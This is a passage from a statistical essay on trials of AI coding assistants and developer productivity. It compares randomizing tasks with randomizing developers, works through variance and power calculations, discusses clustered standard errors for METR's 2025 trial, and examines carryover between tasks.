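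As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect. This makes a flaw in the method less likely, but it can't rule out that engineers adopted the agents just as they were starting a busy project. Microsoft's engineers had also had access to other versions of Copilot for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools, not from using AI for the first time.

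### Why the design can't explain the gap with METR

AI looked helpful in the freelancers' trial, which randomized developers, but Becker and colleagues found a 19% slowdown in METR's trial, which randomized tasks. The choice of what to randomize may not explain the difference, because the trials differ in almost every other respect too. METR's developers used newer tools on large projects they had known for years, and METR paid them by the hour. The freelancers wrote a small program from scratch, with a bonus for speed.

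Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with individual studies typically using only five. They warn against treating results from different settings as equivalent. For example, the 26% from the company trials is how much using AI changed the number of pull requests, while METR's 19% is how much being allowed to use AI changed the time per task.

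If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more pull requests would mean 21% less time for each. That matches Google's estimate, but both confidence intervals are so wide that the match could be a coincidence.

Trials that randomized developers have also produced different results. The estimates from the two that timed a single task differ by 35 percentage points, close to the 40-point gap between Google's estimate and METR's. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that some field experiments found a significant rise in pull requests and others found no significant change. If results vary this much when the unit of assignment stays the same, a difference between two trials with different units is weak evidence that the units caused it.

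Experience might explain part of the gap, since METR's developers knew their projects well. At Microsoft, newer employees who used Copilot increased their pull requests by 39%, compared with 13% for longer-serving ones, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.21). At Google, however, more senior engineers seemed to benefit slightly more, though that difference could easily be chance too. Newer tools can't explain the gap in any simple way, because METR's trial used the most capable tools and had the worst result.

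METR could instead have let eight of its 16 developers use AI on everything and the other eight on nothing, with the same projects, tools and task lists. The result from any one random assignment of developers could be far off, but the average over many assignments would differ from METR's result only to the extent that having AI all the time affects developers differently from having it on half of their tasks. That difference would have to be very large to turn a 19% slowdown into a 21% time saving, and none of these trials measured it.

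## How much more precise is randomizing tasks?

METR listed randomizing developers as one possible design for its next trial, but noted that this "has lower power in detecting productivity effects". That is very likely true for a fixed set of developers with the same number of tasks each. How much power the trial would lose is less obvious, and depends mostly on how much developers still differ in speed after the analysis accounts for the difficulty of their tasks. METR's data suggest that they may differ very little.

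### A model of task times

Suppose J developers do n tasks each. We can write the log of the time that developer i takes on task k as

log Tᵢₖ = μ + aᵢ + (β + vᵢ)·AIᵢₖ + eᵢₖ

- μ is the average log time without AI, and AIᵢₖ is 1 if the developer may use AI on the task and 0 if not.
- aᵢ is how much slower or faster than average the developer usually is without AI. Its variance across developers is A.
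- β is the average effect of AI, and vᵢ is how far the effect on this developer departs from that average. The variance of vᵢ is V, the effect variation between developers.
- eᵢₖ is task noise, meaning everything else that makes one task longer than another. Its variance is E.

The intraclass correlation is A/(A + E), the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between developers.

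In this example, the standard deviations of the three components are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. A developer one standard deviation slower than average takes 1.35 times as long as the average developer. If AI saves 20% of the time on average, it saves 34% for a developer who benefits one standard deviation more than average and 2% for one who benefits one standard deviation less. A task that runs one standard deviation slower than usual takes 1.82 times as long. The intraclass correlation is 0.09/0.45, or 0.20.

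### Deriving the two variances

Start with task-level randomization, and suppose each developer gets AI on exactly half of her tasks. We take her average log time with AI and subtract her average without it. Her usual speed is in both averages, so it cancels. What remains is β + vᵢ plus the difference between two averages of task noise. Each average covers n/2 tasks and has a variance of 2E/n, so their difference has a variance of 4E/n. Her own estimate therefore has a variance of V + 4E/n, and averaging over J developers divides this by J:

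variance (task-level) = V/J + 4E/(Jn)

With developer-level randomization, J/2 developers have AI on all their tasks and J/2 on none. A developer's average log time has a variance of A + V + E/n in the AI group and A + E/n in the other. Averaging over J/2 developers multiplies each of these by 2/J. The two groups contain different people, so their variances add:

variance (developer-level) = (4A + 2V + 4E/n)/J

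Task noise adds 4E/(Jn) to the variance in both designs. The difference between the two variances is (4A + V)/J. Under this model, randomizing tasks is never less precise, and because the difference doesn't depend on n, giving each developer more tasks doesn't reduce it.

The task-level formula comes from research on multisite trials, in which each clinic or school randomizes its own patients or pupils. Raudenbush and Liu (2000) derived it for J sites with n people each in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*. Here each developer is a site, and her tasks are the people. Developer-level randomization corresponds to a cluster-randomized trial, in which everyone at a site gets the same condition. Raudenbush (1997) noted in *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials* that researchers widely regard such trials as imprecise. Moerbeek's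 *Randomization of Clusters Versus Randomization of Persons Within Clusters* calculated the sample sizes that both designs need, and how much the treatment must leak into the control group before randomizing clusters becomes the better choice.

The formulas assume that a developer's usual speed is uncorrelated with how much she gains from AI. If slower developers gain more, AI narrows the differences in speed within the AI group, and the developer-level trial becomes somewhat more precise. In the 16-developer example below, a correlation of −0.5 between aᵢ and vᵢ would reduce that trial's standard error from 0.18 to 0.16. The task-level formula wouldn't change.

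Independent coin flips also rarely split each developer's tasks evenly, so a real task-level trial is slightly less precise than the formula implies. If the analysis has no separate baseline for each developer, uneven splits also let differences in developers' usual speed affect the comparison. This adds roughly 4A/(Jn) to the variance, which is 1/n of the 4A/J in a developer-level trial.

### A trial with 16 developers

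Let J and n both be 16, so the trial has 256 tasks, about as many as METR's 2025 trial. With the standard deviations from the example, the variances are

task-level: 0.04/16 + (4 × 0.36)/256 = 0.0025 + 0.0056 = 0.0081

developer-level: (0.36 + 0.08 + 0.09)/16 = 0.0331

The standard errors are the square roots of these variances, about 0.09 for the task-level trial and 0.18 for the developer-level trial. The developer-level variance is 4.1 times as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of developers, the developer-level trial would need about 65 developers to match the precision of the task-level trial with 16.

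Researchers planning a trial usually convert the standard error into a minimum detectable effect. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) defines this as the smallest true effect that a trial has a high probability of detecting. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the usual formula, which for 80% power and a significance threshold of one in 20 is

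minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

| 16 developers, 16 tasks each | Task-level | Developer-level |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (log scale) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Smallest detectable time saving | 22% | 40% |
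| Smallest detectable slowdown | 29% | 67% |
| Chance of detecting a true 19% slowdown | 49% | 16% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because the standard error also has to be estimated, and there are few developers to estimate it from. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* recommends replacing the two multipliers with larger ones from the t-distribution. Raudenbush and Liu's test likewise has J − 1 degrees of freedom, where J is the number of sites, however many people each site has. With the larger multipliers, the smallest detectable savings rise to about 24% and 42%.

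Even the task-level trial would miss a 19% slowdown about half the time. The developer-level trial would be of little use for effects of that size, because its estimate would be significant only if it showed a slowdown of at least 43% or a time saving of at least 30% (1.96 × 0.18, or 0.36 on the log scale).

### Why more tasks can't replace more developers

In the task-level formula, n appears only in the noise term. If each of the 16 developers did an unlimited number of tasks, the trial would measure the effect of AI on each of them perfectly, but V/J would remain, because another 16 developers would have a different average effect. (Whether the standard error should include this depends on whether the trial is about these 16 people or about developers like them.)

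| Tasks per developer, J = 16 | Standard error, task-level | Standard error, developer-level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.224 |
| 16 | 0.090 | 0.182 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.170 |
| Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.166 |

Increasing the number of tasks per developer from 16 to 64 would add 768 tasks in total. This would cut the standard error of the task-level trial by almost a third but barely reduce that of the developer-level trial, which is limited mainly by having only eight people in each group.

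Raudenbush and Liu showed the same pattern with up to 1,600 people. When they held the number of sites at four and added people at each, power leveled off below 100%. When they held the number of people per site at 20 and added sites, power approached 100%. They also suggested calling effect variation small, medium or large when it is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 times the noise variance. In the example, V is 0.11 times E, so it counts as medium.

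Spreading the same 256 tasks over 64 developers, with four tasks each, gives standard errors of 0.079 for task-level randomization and 0.112 for developer-level randomization. The developer-level trial improves far more and becomes almost as precise as the original task-level trial. Comparing the designs with the same 16 developers is therefore particularly unfavorable to developer-level randomization. A company that can include hundreds of its developers may not need the extra precision of randomizing tasks.

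Recruiting people is expensive, though. Raudenbush and Liu worked out the number of people per site that gives the most power for a fixed budget. For a task-level trial, their formula becomes

best n = 2 × √(E/V) × √(cost of adding a developer ÷ cost of one task)

In the example, 2 × √(E/V) is 6. METR's tasks took about two hours each, and Becker and colleagues report that each developer spent less than five paid hours on calls, surveys and other overhead. Counting only these payments, adding a developer cost at most 2.5 times as much as adding a task, and the best n would be nine or ten tasks per developer. METR's average was about 15, which would be best if adding a developer cost as much as six or seven tasks. That is plausible if we include staff time for recruiting and training. In a developer-level trial, the 6 becomes 1.8, so at a cost ratio of 2.5 each developer should do only about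 three tasks.

### How much does AI's effect vary between developers?

The V of 0.04 in the example is an assumption. V is hard to measure because each developer's own estimate contains a lot of task noise. With 15 tasks per developer and the example's E, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.31, which is larger than the 0.2 (the square root of V) we would be trying to detect.

Becker and colleagues estimated that AI slowed 75% of their developers. Noise alone could make AI appear to have helped the other quarter. If AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about 71% would still appear slower and 29% faster. If the true effects varied across developers with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 68% would appear slower. With 16 developers, the observed 75% is consistent with either case.

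Raudenbush and Liu estimate V by taking the variance of the site estimates and subtracting 4E/n, the part due to noise. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) develops a corrected estimator for trials with few people per site, which resemble trials with few tasks per developer. But a trial may still have too little data to detect variation in the effect. In the 16-developer example, Raudenbush and Liu's test would detect it less than 30% of the time. Adding tasks per developer would help detect this variation more than it would help estimate the average effect.

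METR's second trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fitted a model that gives each developer their own baseline and AI effect. The average speedup was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. Such models pull noisy individual estimates toward the average, so the true effects probably vary more than the fitted ones. If we assume normally distributed effects, 14 tasks per developer and the example's E, a largest value of 25% among 57 people corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19. This calculation is crude because it relies on a single extreme value, but the result is close to the assumed 0.2. The population value could be higher, since some developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part.

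METR's published confidence intervals for this trial also show how much the number of developers matters. They imply a standard error of about 0.14 for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 0.06 for the 47 new ones, a ratio of 2.3. If developers in both groups did about the same number of tasks each, the model predicts a ratio of 2.2, the square root of 47/10.

Even trials with thousands of developers could get different results, because they recruit different people, choose different projects and measure time in different ways. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* adds a variance for these differences to METR's 2025 result. This variance can't be estimated from a single trial, so the reanalysis tries several assumptions about it, most of them based on collections of medical or economic trials. It estimates a probability of only 66% to 79% that the average effect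 across such trials is a slowdown. That estimate depends heavily on whether trials of AI tools vary as much as trials of medicines do. A single trial can't reduce this uncertainty, whether it randomizes tasks or developers.

### What the usual claim counts

Methodologists usually describe within-person comparisons as much stronger. *PLanet* (2025), which describes software for analyzing experimental designs, states that such comparisons need fewer participants because they remove variation between people. *Increasing Validity Through Replication* (2020), about an experiment on test-driven development, gives the same reason and adds that each participant supplies several measurements. Its 18 participants could provide up to 72 data points over four sessions.

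The second reason is an argument for collecting more data, which a developer-level trial can also do by giving each developer several tasks. Published comparisons often combine the two reasons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a finding by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that within-person designs in survey experiments have standard errors 20% to 58% lower. But showing each respondent both versions of a question doubles the number of answers, which would cut the standard error by 29% even if a person's two answers were unrelated.

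In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalyzed one such survey and found that using both answers roughly doubled efficiency compared with using only the first. They also showed analytically that the gain grows with the correlation between a person's two answers, and that it can disappear if the correlation is weak or negative and the second answers are unusually noisy.

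For AI trials with equal numbers of tasks, only the first reason remains, so the answer depends on how large A is. Software engineers have long believed that it is very large. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) cites an old experiment in which the difference between programmers reached 28 to 1. In Google's trial, Paradis and colleagues recorded times from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes on the same task, a ratio of more than 60 to 1.

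Extreme ratios like these exaggerate A, because someone's time on one task reflects luck as well as usual speed. In the example, the middle 95% of developers differ in usual speed by a factor of about 3, but the middle 95% of single task times differ by a factor of 14. That total spread is realistic, since the confidence interval from Google's trial implies a standard deviation of about 0.68 for log times, close to the example's 0.67 for speed and noise together. But a trial with one task per person can't separate speed from noise.

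Separating the variation between developers from the variation within them takes several tasks per person. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021), a trial of an earlier coding tool, split its unexplained variation into these two parts. *Power contours* (2019) compared the two in a range of psychology and neuroscience experiments and found that the variation within people was larger in every one. It cautions against assuming that such figures carry over to other settings, so they may not hold for programming.

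### How forecasts shrink the gap

METR's data suggest that A can be very small. In the 2025 trial, the forecasts already captured most of the differences between the 16 developers, and Becker and colleagues found that developer identity explained only "minimal variation" beyond the forecasts. *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise based on the trial, gives experience and projects as reasons the developers might differ.

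If A is zero and the rest of the example stays the same, the developer-level variance falls to (0.08 + 0.09)/16, or 0.0106. The developer-level trial then has a standard error of about 0.10 and can detect savings as small as 25%, compared with 0.09 and 22% for the task-level trial. The developer-level trial would need 21 developers to match the precision of the task-level trial with 16. E can stay the same in this comparison because METR's standard error of 0.08 implies that task noise had a standard deviation of about 0.62 after accounting for the forecasts.

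But "minimal" isn't zero, and even small values of A strongly affect the standard error of a developer-level trial. The standard error of the task-level trial is 0.09 in every row of this table.

| Standard deviation of usual speed after forecasts | Intraclass correlation | Standard error, developer-level | Developers needed to match 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 21 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 32 |
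| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 65 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 198 |

An intraclass correlation of 0.06 means that developer identity explains 6% of the remaining variation between tasks. That is enough to double the number of developers needed, though many researchers would call it minimal. Averaging over 16 tasks removes most of the noise from a developer's mean time but not the effect of her usual speed, so differences in speed between developers that hardly matter for single tasks become important for the averages. METR's 16 developers are too few to distinguish reliably between the first two rows.

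The table keeps task noise fixed. If we instead fix the total variation, a higher intraclass correlation leaves less noise within each developer, so comparisons within developers become more precise. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) makes this point for multisite trials. With total variation fixed, raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.50 lowers the standard error from 0.090 to 0.078 when tasks are randomized, but raises it from 0.182 to 0.255 when developers are randomized.

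### Would forecasts work as well between developers?

In a task-level trial, a developer's forecasts only have to distinguish her harder tasks from her easier ones. Suppose Ana's tasks usually take as long as she forecasts, while Ben's take 50% longer than he forecasts. Ben is too optimistic both with and without AI, so his optimism cancels when we compare his tasks with AI to his tasks without it.

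If the trial randomizes developers and Ben is assigned to the AI group, his optimism looks like a slowdown from AI. Once we adjust for forecasts, A then measures differences in how people forecast, not in how fast they work. Two equally fast developers can differ widely after the adjustment, and a very slow developer can be exactly average if she knows she is slow.

METR's result therefore means that its developers' forecasts were off by similar proportions on average, which isn't surprising for people who knew their projects so well. Junior developers, or people new to a codebase, might differ much more in how optimistic they are. One small group of experts is not enough evidence to plan a developer-level trial around an A of zero.

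Before assigning anyone, researchers could have every developer forecast and complete a few tasks without AI, then adjust the analysis for how far off each person's forecasts were. Raudenbush studied when a measurement taken before treatment makes a cluster-randomized trial more precise. In the example with A at 0.09, four such tasks per developer would reduce the standard error from 0.18 to about 0.15, and 16 would reduce it to about 0.12. But 16 preliminary tasks would double the work in the trial, and the trial would still be less precise than one that randomized the original tasks.

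To adjust safely for forecasts, a developer-level trial also has to list the tasks and collect everyone's forecasts before the only random assignment, which happens at the start. Someone who has worked with AI for two months may have lost her sense of how long a task takes without it, and if her forecasts drift, adjusting for them can hide part of AI's effect or create a false one. METR's developers could safely add tasks during the study because they made each forecast before that task was randomized.

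## Should standard errors be clustered by developer?

METR calculated its interval of +2% to +39% as if the 246 issues were independent observations, although only 16 people worked on them. This may be a mistake, depending on how the trial assigned AI and which developers the result should describe. Treating tasks as independent is always a mistake in a trial that randomizes developers and gives each several tasks.

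### What clustering corrects

Suppose a trial randomizes 16 developers, and each does 16 tasks. If a slow developer ends up in the AI group, her tasks will tend to run long. An analysis that treats tasks as independent counts them as 16 pieces of evidence against AI, when they mostly reflect her being slow. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each developer's tasks as a group.

The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the estimate:

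design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

If a trial randomizes 16 developers with 16 tasks each and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2, or 4. The 256 tasks then contain as much information as 64 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores clustering is half as large as it should be. If AI had no effect, about one in three such trials would produce a significant result, instead of one in 20.

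Collecting more tasks from the same developers makes the error worse. With 64 tasks per developer, the design effect is 13.6, and nearly 60% of trials of a useless tool would show a statistically significant effect. In the Upwork and Google trials, each developer did only one task, so the design effect is 1 and clustering by developer changes nothing.

Standard errors should be clustered by whatever unit was randomly assigned. For the developers whom Microsoft randomized by team, that means clustering by team. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program given to either all or none of the farmers in a village, where researchers should cluster by village.

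### Why randomizing tasks changes the answer

Both calculations use each task's residual, which is its actual log time minus the log time the regression predicts. For an unclustered standard error, the software squares every residual and adds up the squares. For a clustered one, it first adds up each developer's residuals, with a plus sign for AI-allowed tasks and a minus sign for AI-disallowed ones, then squares each developer's total and adds up those squares. The table shows both calculations for three invented developers with four tasks each, leaving out the scaling that both methods share.

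| Developer | Residuals with AI | Residuals without AI | Sum of squares (unclustered) | Squared total (clustered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally slow, AI on every task | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | none | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Generally slow, AI on half | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gains less from AI than average, AI on half | 0.3, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

If a slow developer has AI on all four of her tasks, her residuals add up, and clustering quadruples her contribution to the variance. If she has AI on only two of them, her slowness affects both conditions equally and cancels out. But if a developer gains unusually little from AI, her residuals add up even when she works in both conditions. Clustering therefore matters in a task-level trial mainly when AI's effect varies between developers.

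A common version of the design effect wrongly implies that clustering can't matter in a trial that randomizes tasks. The formula multiplies the intraclass correlation by the correlation between the assignments of tasks in the same group, which is zero when each task is assigned independently.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) built a counterexample in an earlier draft of their paper. They simulated about 100,000 people in 100 groups and assigned treatment to each person by coin flip. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others. Both correlations in the formula were only 0.001, but clustering raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100.

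Surprisingly, the unclustered standard error of 0.004 was the right one. The sample included all 100 groups in the population, so there were no other groups whose effects might have differed. When the researchers redrew the sample 10,000 times, the unclustered intervals contained the true average effect about as often as they should, while the clustered ones were far too wide.

### These 16 developers, or developers like them?

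Abadie and colleagues conclude that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled people and assigned the treatment, not on whether the residuals within a group are correlated. If researchers draw individuals at random from a population and randomly assign each one independently, they shouldn't cluster the standard errors, even if doing so would change them a great deal.

In a task-level trial, the coin flips give no reason to cluster, which leaves the sampling of developers. Let q be the share of the developers we care about who are in the trial. In the notation of the previous section, with equal numbers of tasks and AI allowed on half of them, the result of Abadie and colleagues comes to approximately

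variance = (1 − q) × V/J + 4E/(Jn)

As before, V is the effect variation between the J developers, and E is the noise in their n tasks each.

If a company randomizes tasks for all 16 of its developers and only wants to know about them, q is 1, the first term disappears, and the standard error in the example is 0.075. If the 16 are a random sample from many thousands, q is close to zero and the standard error is 0.090. A clustered standard error always estimates the second figure, so it is too large for the company's question.

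The gap is modest here because each developer does only 16 tasks, but it can be much larger with large groups. In one simulation based on US census data, Abadie and colleagues grouped people by state and assigned treatment individually, with effects that varied widely between states. The clustered standard error averaged 29 times the true one.

Researchers can't learn q from their data. Task data may show that AI helps some developers more than others, but not whether the audience cares about developers outside the trial. Running the analysis both ways and choosing the larger standard error doesn't solve this, because one measures uncertainty about the effect on developers in the trial and the other measures uncertainty about the effect on a wider group.

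*Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025), a critique of METR's trial, illustrates the narrower question with playing cards. If you lay cards face down and turn over a random half, the share of red cards in that half is a reasonable estimate of the share in the other half. METR's coin flips likewise revealed one of the two possible times for each issue. This reasoning covers the issues in the trial and requires no assumptions about other developers.

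For the wider question, the 16 developers would have to be a random sample of some population, but they were volunteers METR had recruited. Becker and colleagues give this as a reason not to cluster. In a footnote, they write that the advice of Abadie and colleagues doesn't necessarily call for clustering when developers are sampled non-randomly and each issue is assigned separately, but that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the sampling as random.

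The footnote justifies the interval as a statement about these 16 people, but it gives weaker support for treating the result as evidence about experienced open-source developers in general, which is how most readers use it. For that wider question, having only 16 developers still creates uncertainty even though they weren't recruited at random, and the non-random recruitment may add bias that no standard error includes. Even a clustered interval is therefore probably too narrow.

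### The intervals METR compared

Becker and colleagues used HC3 standard errors by default. These allow the scatter to be larger for some issues than for others, but treat all issues as independent. They also enlarge the residuals of issues with unusual values, such as a very long forecast, because such issues pull the fitted line towards them, making their residuals too small.

The researchers then tried three kinds of alternative. Ordinary clustering by developer gave a similar interval, as did two corrected versions, CR2 and CR3, which enlarge the residuals of a whole developer much as HC3 enlarges those of a single issue. The third was a two-stage bootstrap, which draws 16 developers at random with replacement, then draws issues with replacement from each, and repeats the regression on many such datasets. The paper's text describes the bootstrap interval as "somewhat wider" but doesn't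 state its bounds.

The clustered and unclustered intervals are similar, which is weak evidence that AI's effect doesn't vary enormously between developers. If it did, clustering would probably have widened the interval noticeably. But with only 16 developers, the estimate of that variation is rough.

The wider bootstrap interval is weak evidence of such variation, because this kind of bootstrap tends to count task noise twice. Estimates for individual developers already differ partly because of task noise, so resampling developers includes that noise once, and resampling their issues adds it again. In the 16-developer example, this would give a standard error of about 0.11 instead of 0.09. Resampling only the developers, with each one's set of issues left intact, would avoid the double counting.

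Recht objects to the regression itself because it assumes that the unexplained parts of the task times are independent. Developers chose the order of their issues, and someone who has done three in a row may be tired by the fourth. The regression also assumes that AI changes everyone's time by the same percentage.

Clustering by developer deals with part of this objection. It allows for any pattern of correlation among one developer's issues, including a run of slow ones on a tiring day, but it can't remove the bias that would arise if developers saved their best hours for one condition. The assumption of a single effect matters less than it seems, because the regression still estimates an average when AI's effect varies, and the variation mainly affects the standard error.

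Recht would prefer to report only the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition. That would avoid the modeling assumptions but bring back the chance imbalance in difficulty that the forecasts correct. He also asked METR to release a simple file with each task's developer, condition and time. METR has published the data from both of its trials, so anyone can compare these methods.

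### Few developers and unequal task counts

The theory of Abadie and colleagues assumes many sampled groups whose sizes aren't too unequal. It therefore helps researchers decide which standard error to aim for, but not how to estimate it from 16 developers.

When a trial has few developers, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, because the regression was fitted to those same developers. They are also imprecise. Even under ideal conditions, a standard error based on 16 developers is typically off by about 18%, so a clustered interval may be narrower than an unclustered one by chance.

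Unequal task counts make both problems worse. Suppose four developers do 34 tasks each and twelve do 10 each, so the total is still 256. The four busiest developers supply more than half of the data. In terms of effect variation, the trial is only as informative as one with about 11 developers with equal task counts.

Unequal task counts also affect what a regression estimates. If it pools all tasks, developers who do more of them get more weight, so it estimates the average effect per task. The average effect per developer could be different, for instance if the developers who do the most tasks are also the most skilled with AI. Researchers can estimate it by calculating a separate effect for each developer and averaging the 16 results, then use the scatter of those results to calculate a standard error. The drawback is that a developer with four tasks then counts as much as one with 34.

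CR2 is the simplest correction to the clustered standard error. It reduces the downward bias, and analysts usually combine it with a multiplier from the t-distribution instead of 1.96. With 16 equally informative developers, the multiplier is 2.13. When a few developers dominate the data, the multiplier should be larger, and software can calculate it from each developer's task count.

The wild cluster bootstrap assumes that AI has no effect and fits the regression without the AI term. For each developer, the software randomly either keeps all of her residuals or reverses all their signs. It adds these residuals to the predicted times, estimates AI's effect in the artificial data, and repeats this thousands of times. The real estimate is significant at the 5% level if, after each estimate is divided by its standard error, it is more extreme than 95% of the artificial ones. Sixteen developers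 allow 65,536 patterns of signs, which is enough for the test. Five allow only 32, and because reversing every sign gives an equally extreme result, the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

A randomization test instead repeats the trial's random assignment. If AI made no difference to any task, each task would have taken the same time under any assignment. Researchers can therefore reassign the tasks by computer thousands of times and see how often chance produces an estimate as large as the real one. The reassignment has to follow the trial's own procedure, which for METR's trial means separate coin flips for most issues and the block scheme for the first 25. For a developer-level trial, it means reassigning whole developers. With only four developers, two in each group, there are six possible assignments, and the smallest possible p-value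 is one in three.

This test works with few developers and needs no assumptions about how tasks by the same person are correlated. But it only tests whether AI affected any of the tasks in the trial, so a significant result doesn't show that the average developer elsewhere would be slower.

A mixed model can directly estimate the effect of AI in the wider population of developers. It assumes that developers' usual speeds and their gains from AI each follow a bell curve, and estimates how wide those curves are. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* suggests such a model for METR's data and asks students whether the effect of AI should be allowed to vary by developer. It should if the goal is to draw conclusions about the wider population. A model in which only usual speed varies leaves out the V/J term, so its interval applies only to these 16 developers, even though the model seems to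 account for differences between developers.

With 16 developers, allowing the effect to vary can still make the interval too narrow, because the estimate of V may be zero when the true value isn't. TFD's model of METR's later trial uses data from more developers (57) to estimate this variation.

### What a lower bound of +2% implies

Recht repeats a rule of thumb from another commenter, Akhil Rao, that a result is fragile when its interval ends so close to zero. The interval in METR's trial would include zero if the standard error were roughly 13% larger, and a clustered standard error based on 16 developers is typically off by more than that.

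The next table shows what would happen under different assumptions. The last two rows add V/J to the variance, using the standard deviation of 0.2 from the earlier example for how much the effect varies between developers.

| Assumption | Standard error | Multiplier | Change in completion time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interval | 0.079 | 1.96 | +2% to +39% |
| t-distribution for 16 developers | 0.079 | 2.13 | +1% to +41% |
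| Effect varies between developers | 0.093 | 1.96 | −1% to +43% |
| Both | 0.093 | 2.13 | −2% to +45% |

Even with a multiplier of 1.96, the interval includes zero if the standard deviation of the effect across developers is about 0.17 or more. The true standard deviation could easily be above or below that. METR's own clustered intervals suggest it may be lower, while the rough calculation from METR's later trial gave 0.19.

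A cruder check counts developers and needs no standard errors. AI seemed to slow 12 of the 16. If AI were equally likely to slow or speed up each developer, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. The check has little power because it ignores the size of each effect and the number of tasks it was based on, but its result is also close to the usual threshold without clearly passing it.

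Whether the slowdown is statistically significant depends on the choice of standard error. The p-value is about 0.03 for the published interval and 0.06 if the effect varies between developers. Either way, the trial gives moderate evidence of a slowdown, and a large time saving for developers like these seems unlikely. The finding that the developers overestimated AI hardly depends on clustering, because even with the larger standard error, the measured effect is more than four standard errors from the saving they thought they had made.

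## Can AI use on one task affect another task?

The condition assigned to one task can affect the result of a later task, which is called carryover. Suppose a developer asks an AI tool to explain an unfamiliar part of the codebase on Monday, and on Tuesday she fixes a bug there without AI. Monday's explanation makes the fix faster, but the trial counts Tuesday's time as what she can do without AI. Standard errors cannot correct for carryover, even if they are clustered.

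### The no-interference assumption

Task-level randomization assumes that the time a task takes depends on whether that task is assigned to AI, and not on how other tasks are assigned. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. If a developer has 16 tasks, coin flips can produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 assignments, and each task could take a different time under every one of them. The assumption reduces this to two possible times per task, one with AI and one without.

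If the assumption fails, the estimate holds only for someone who has AI for about half of her other tasks. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to use AI on her next task. But a company deciding whether to adopt AI needs to compare having AI for every task with having it for none. Below, a trial "overstates" or "understates" the benefit of AI if its estimate is too high or too low for the company's comparison.

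### One set of task times, two explanations

Suppose tasks take 100 minutes for developers who never use AI. Suppose also that using AI on a task cuts its time by 10%, and that using AI at all cuts the time of every task by a further 10%, perhaps because developers learn about the codebase from the AI.

In a task-level trial, everyone uses AI on some tasks, so AI-disallowed tasks take 90 minutes instead of 100. AI-allowed tasks take 81 minutes, so AI seems to save 10%. A developer-level trial compares 81 minutes for developers with AI to 100 minutes for developers without it, a saving of 19%. The task-level trial misses the 10% reduction from 100 minutes to 90 because that reduction affects both conditions equally.

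Carryover may also shorten only the AI-disallowed tasks. Suppose AI saves developers 19% on the task where they use it, and what they learn from it saves them 10% on later tasks without AI. That learning saves no additional time on later tasks with AI, because they could ask the tool again. The times are again 81 minutes with AI and 90 without, so carryover reduces the measured benefit from 19% to 10%.

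| Saving on the task itself | Carryover | AI-allowed task | AI-disallowed task | Task-level estimate | Developer-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 90 min | 100 min | 10% less time | 10% less time |
| 10% | Every task 10% faster | 81 min | 90 min | 10% less time | 19% less time |
| 19% | AI-disallowed tasks 10% faster | 81 min | 90 min | 10% less time | 19% less time |
| 19% | AI-disallowed tasks 10% slower | 81 min | 110 min | 26% less time | 19% less time |

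The two middle rows have identical task times, so even an enormous task-level trial couldn't tell them apart.

If carryover is equally strong whether developers can use AI on half of their tasks or all of them, AI-allowed tasks take the same time in both kinds of trial. The estimates then differ only because of carryover onto the AI-disallowed tasks. A task-level trial understates the benefit of AI if carryover speeds those tasks up, and overstates it if carryover slows them down.

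### What developers learn about the codebase

Becker and colleagues report that one developer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of warning, and Cursor found a helper function the developer hadn't known about. The developer could then use that function in later tasks without AI. Learning of this kind makes a task-level trial understate AI's benefit.

AI can also leave gaps in a developer's knowledge. Someone who accepts generated code without working through it may have to study that part of the project later, during a task where she can't use AI. The trial would then overstate AI's benefit, as it would if developers gradually lost their ability to program without AI.

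Probably neither effect was large in METR's 2025 trial. The developers had made an average of 1,500 commits to their projects, and 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code they used. Such carryover could matter much more for new employees, who still have most of the codebase to learn.

### Do later tasks suffer from AI-written code?

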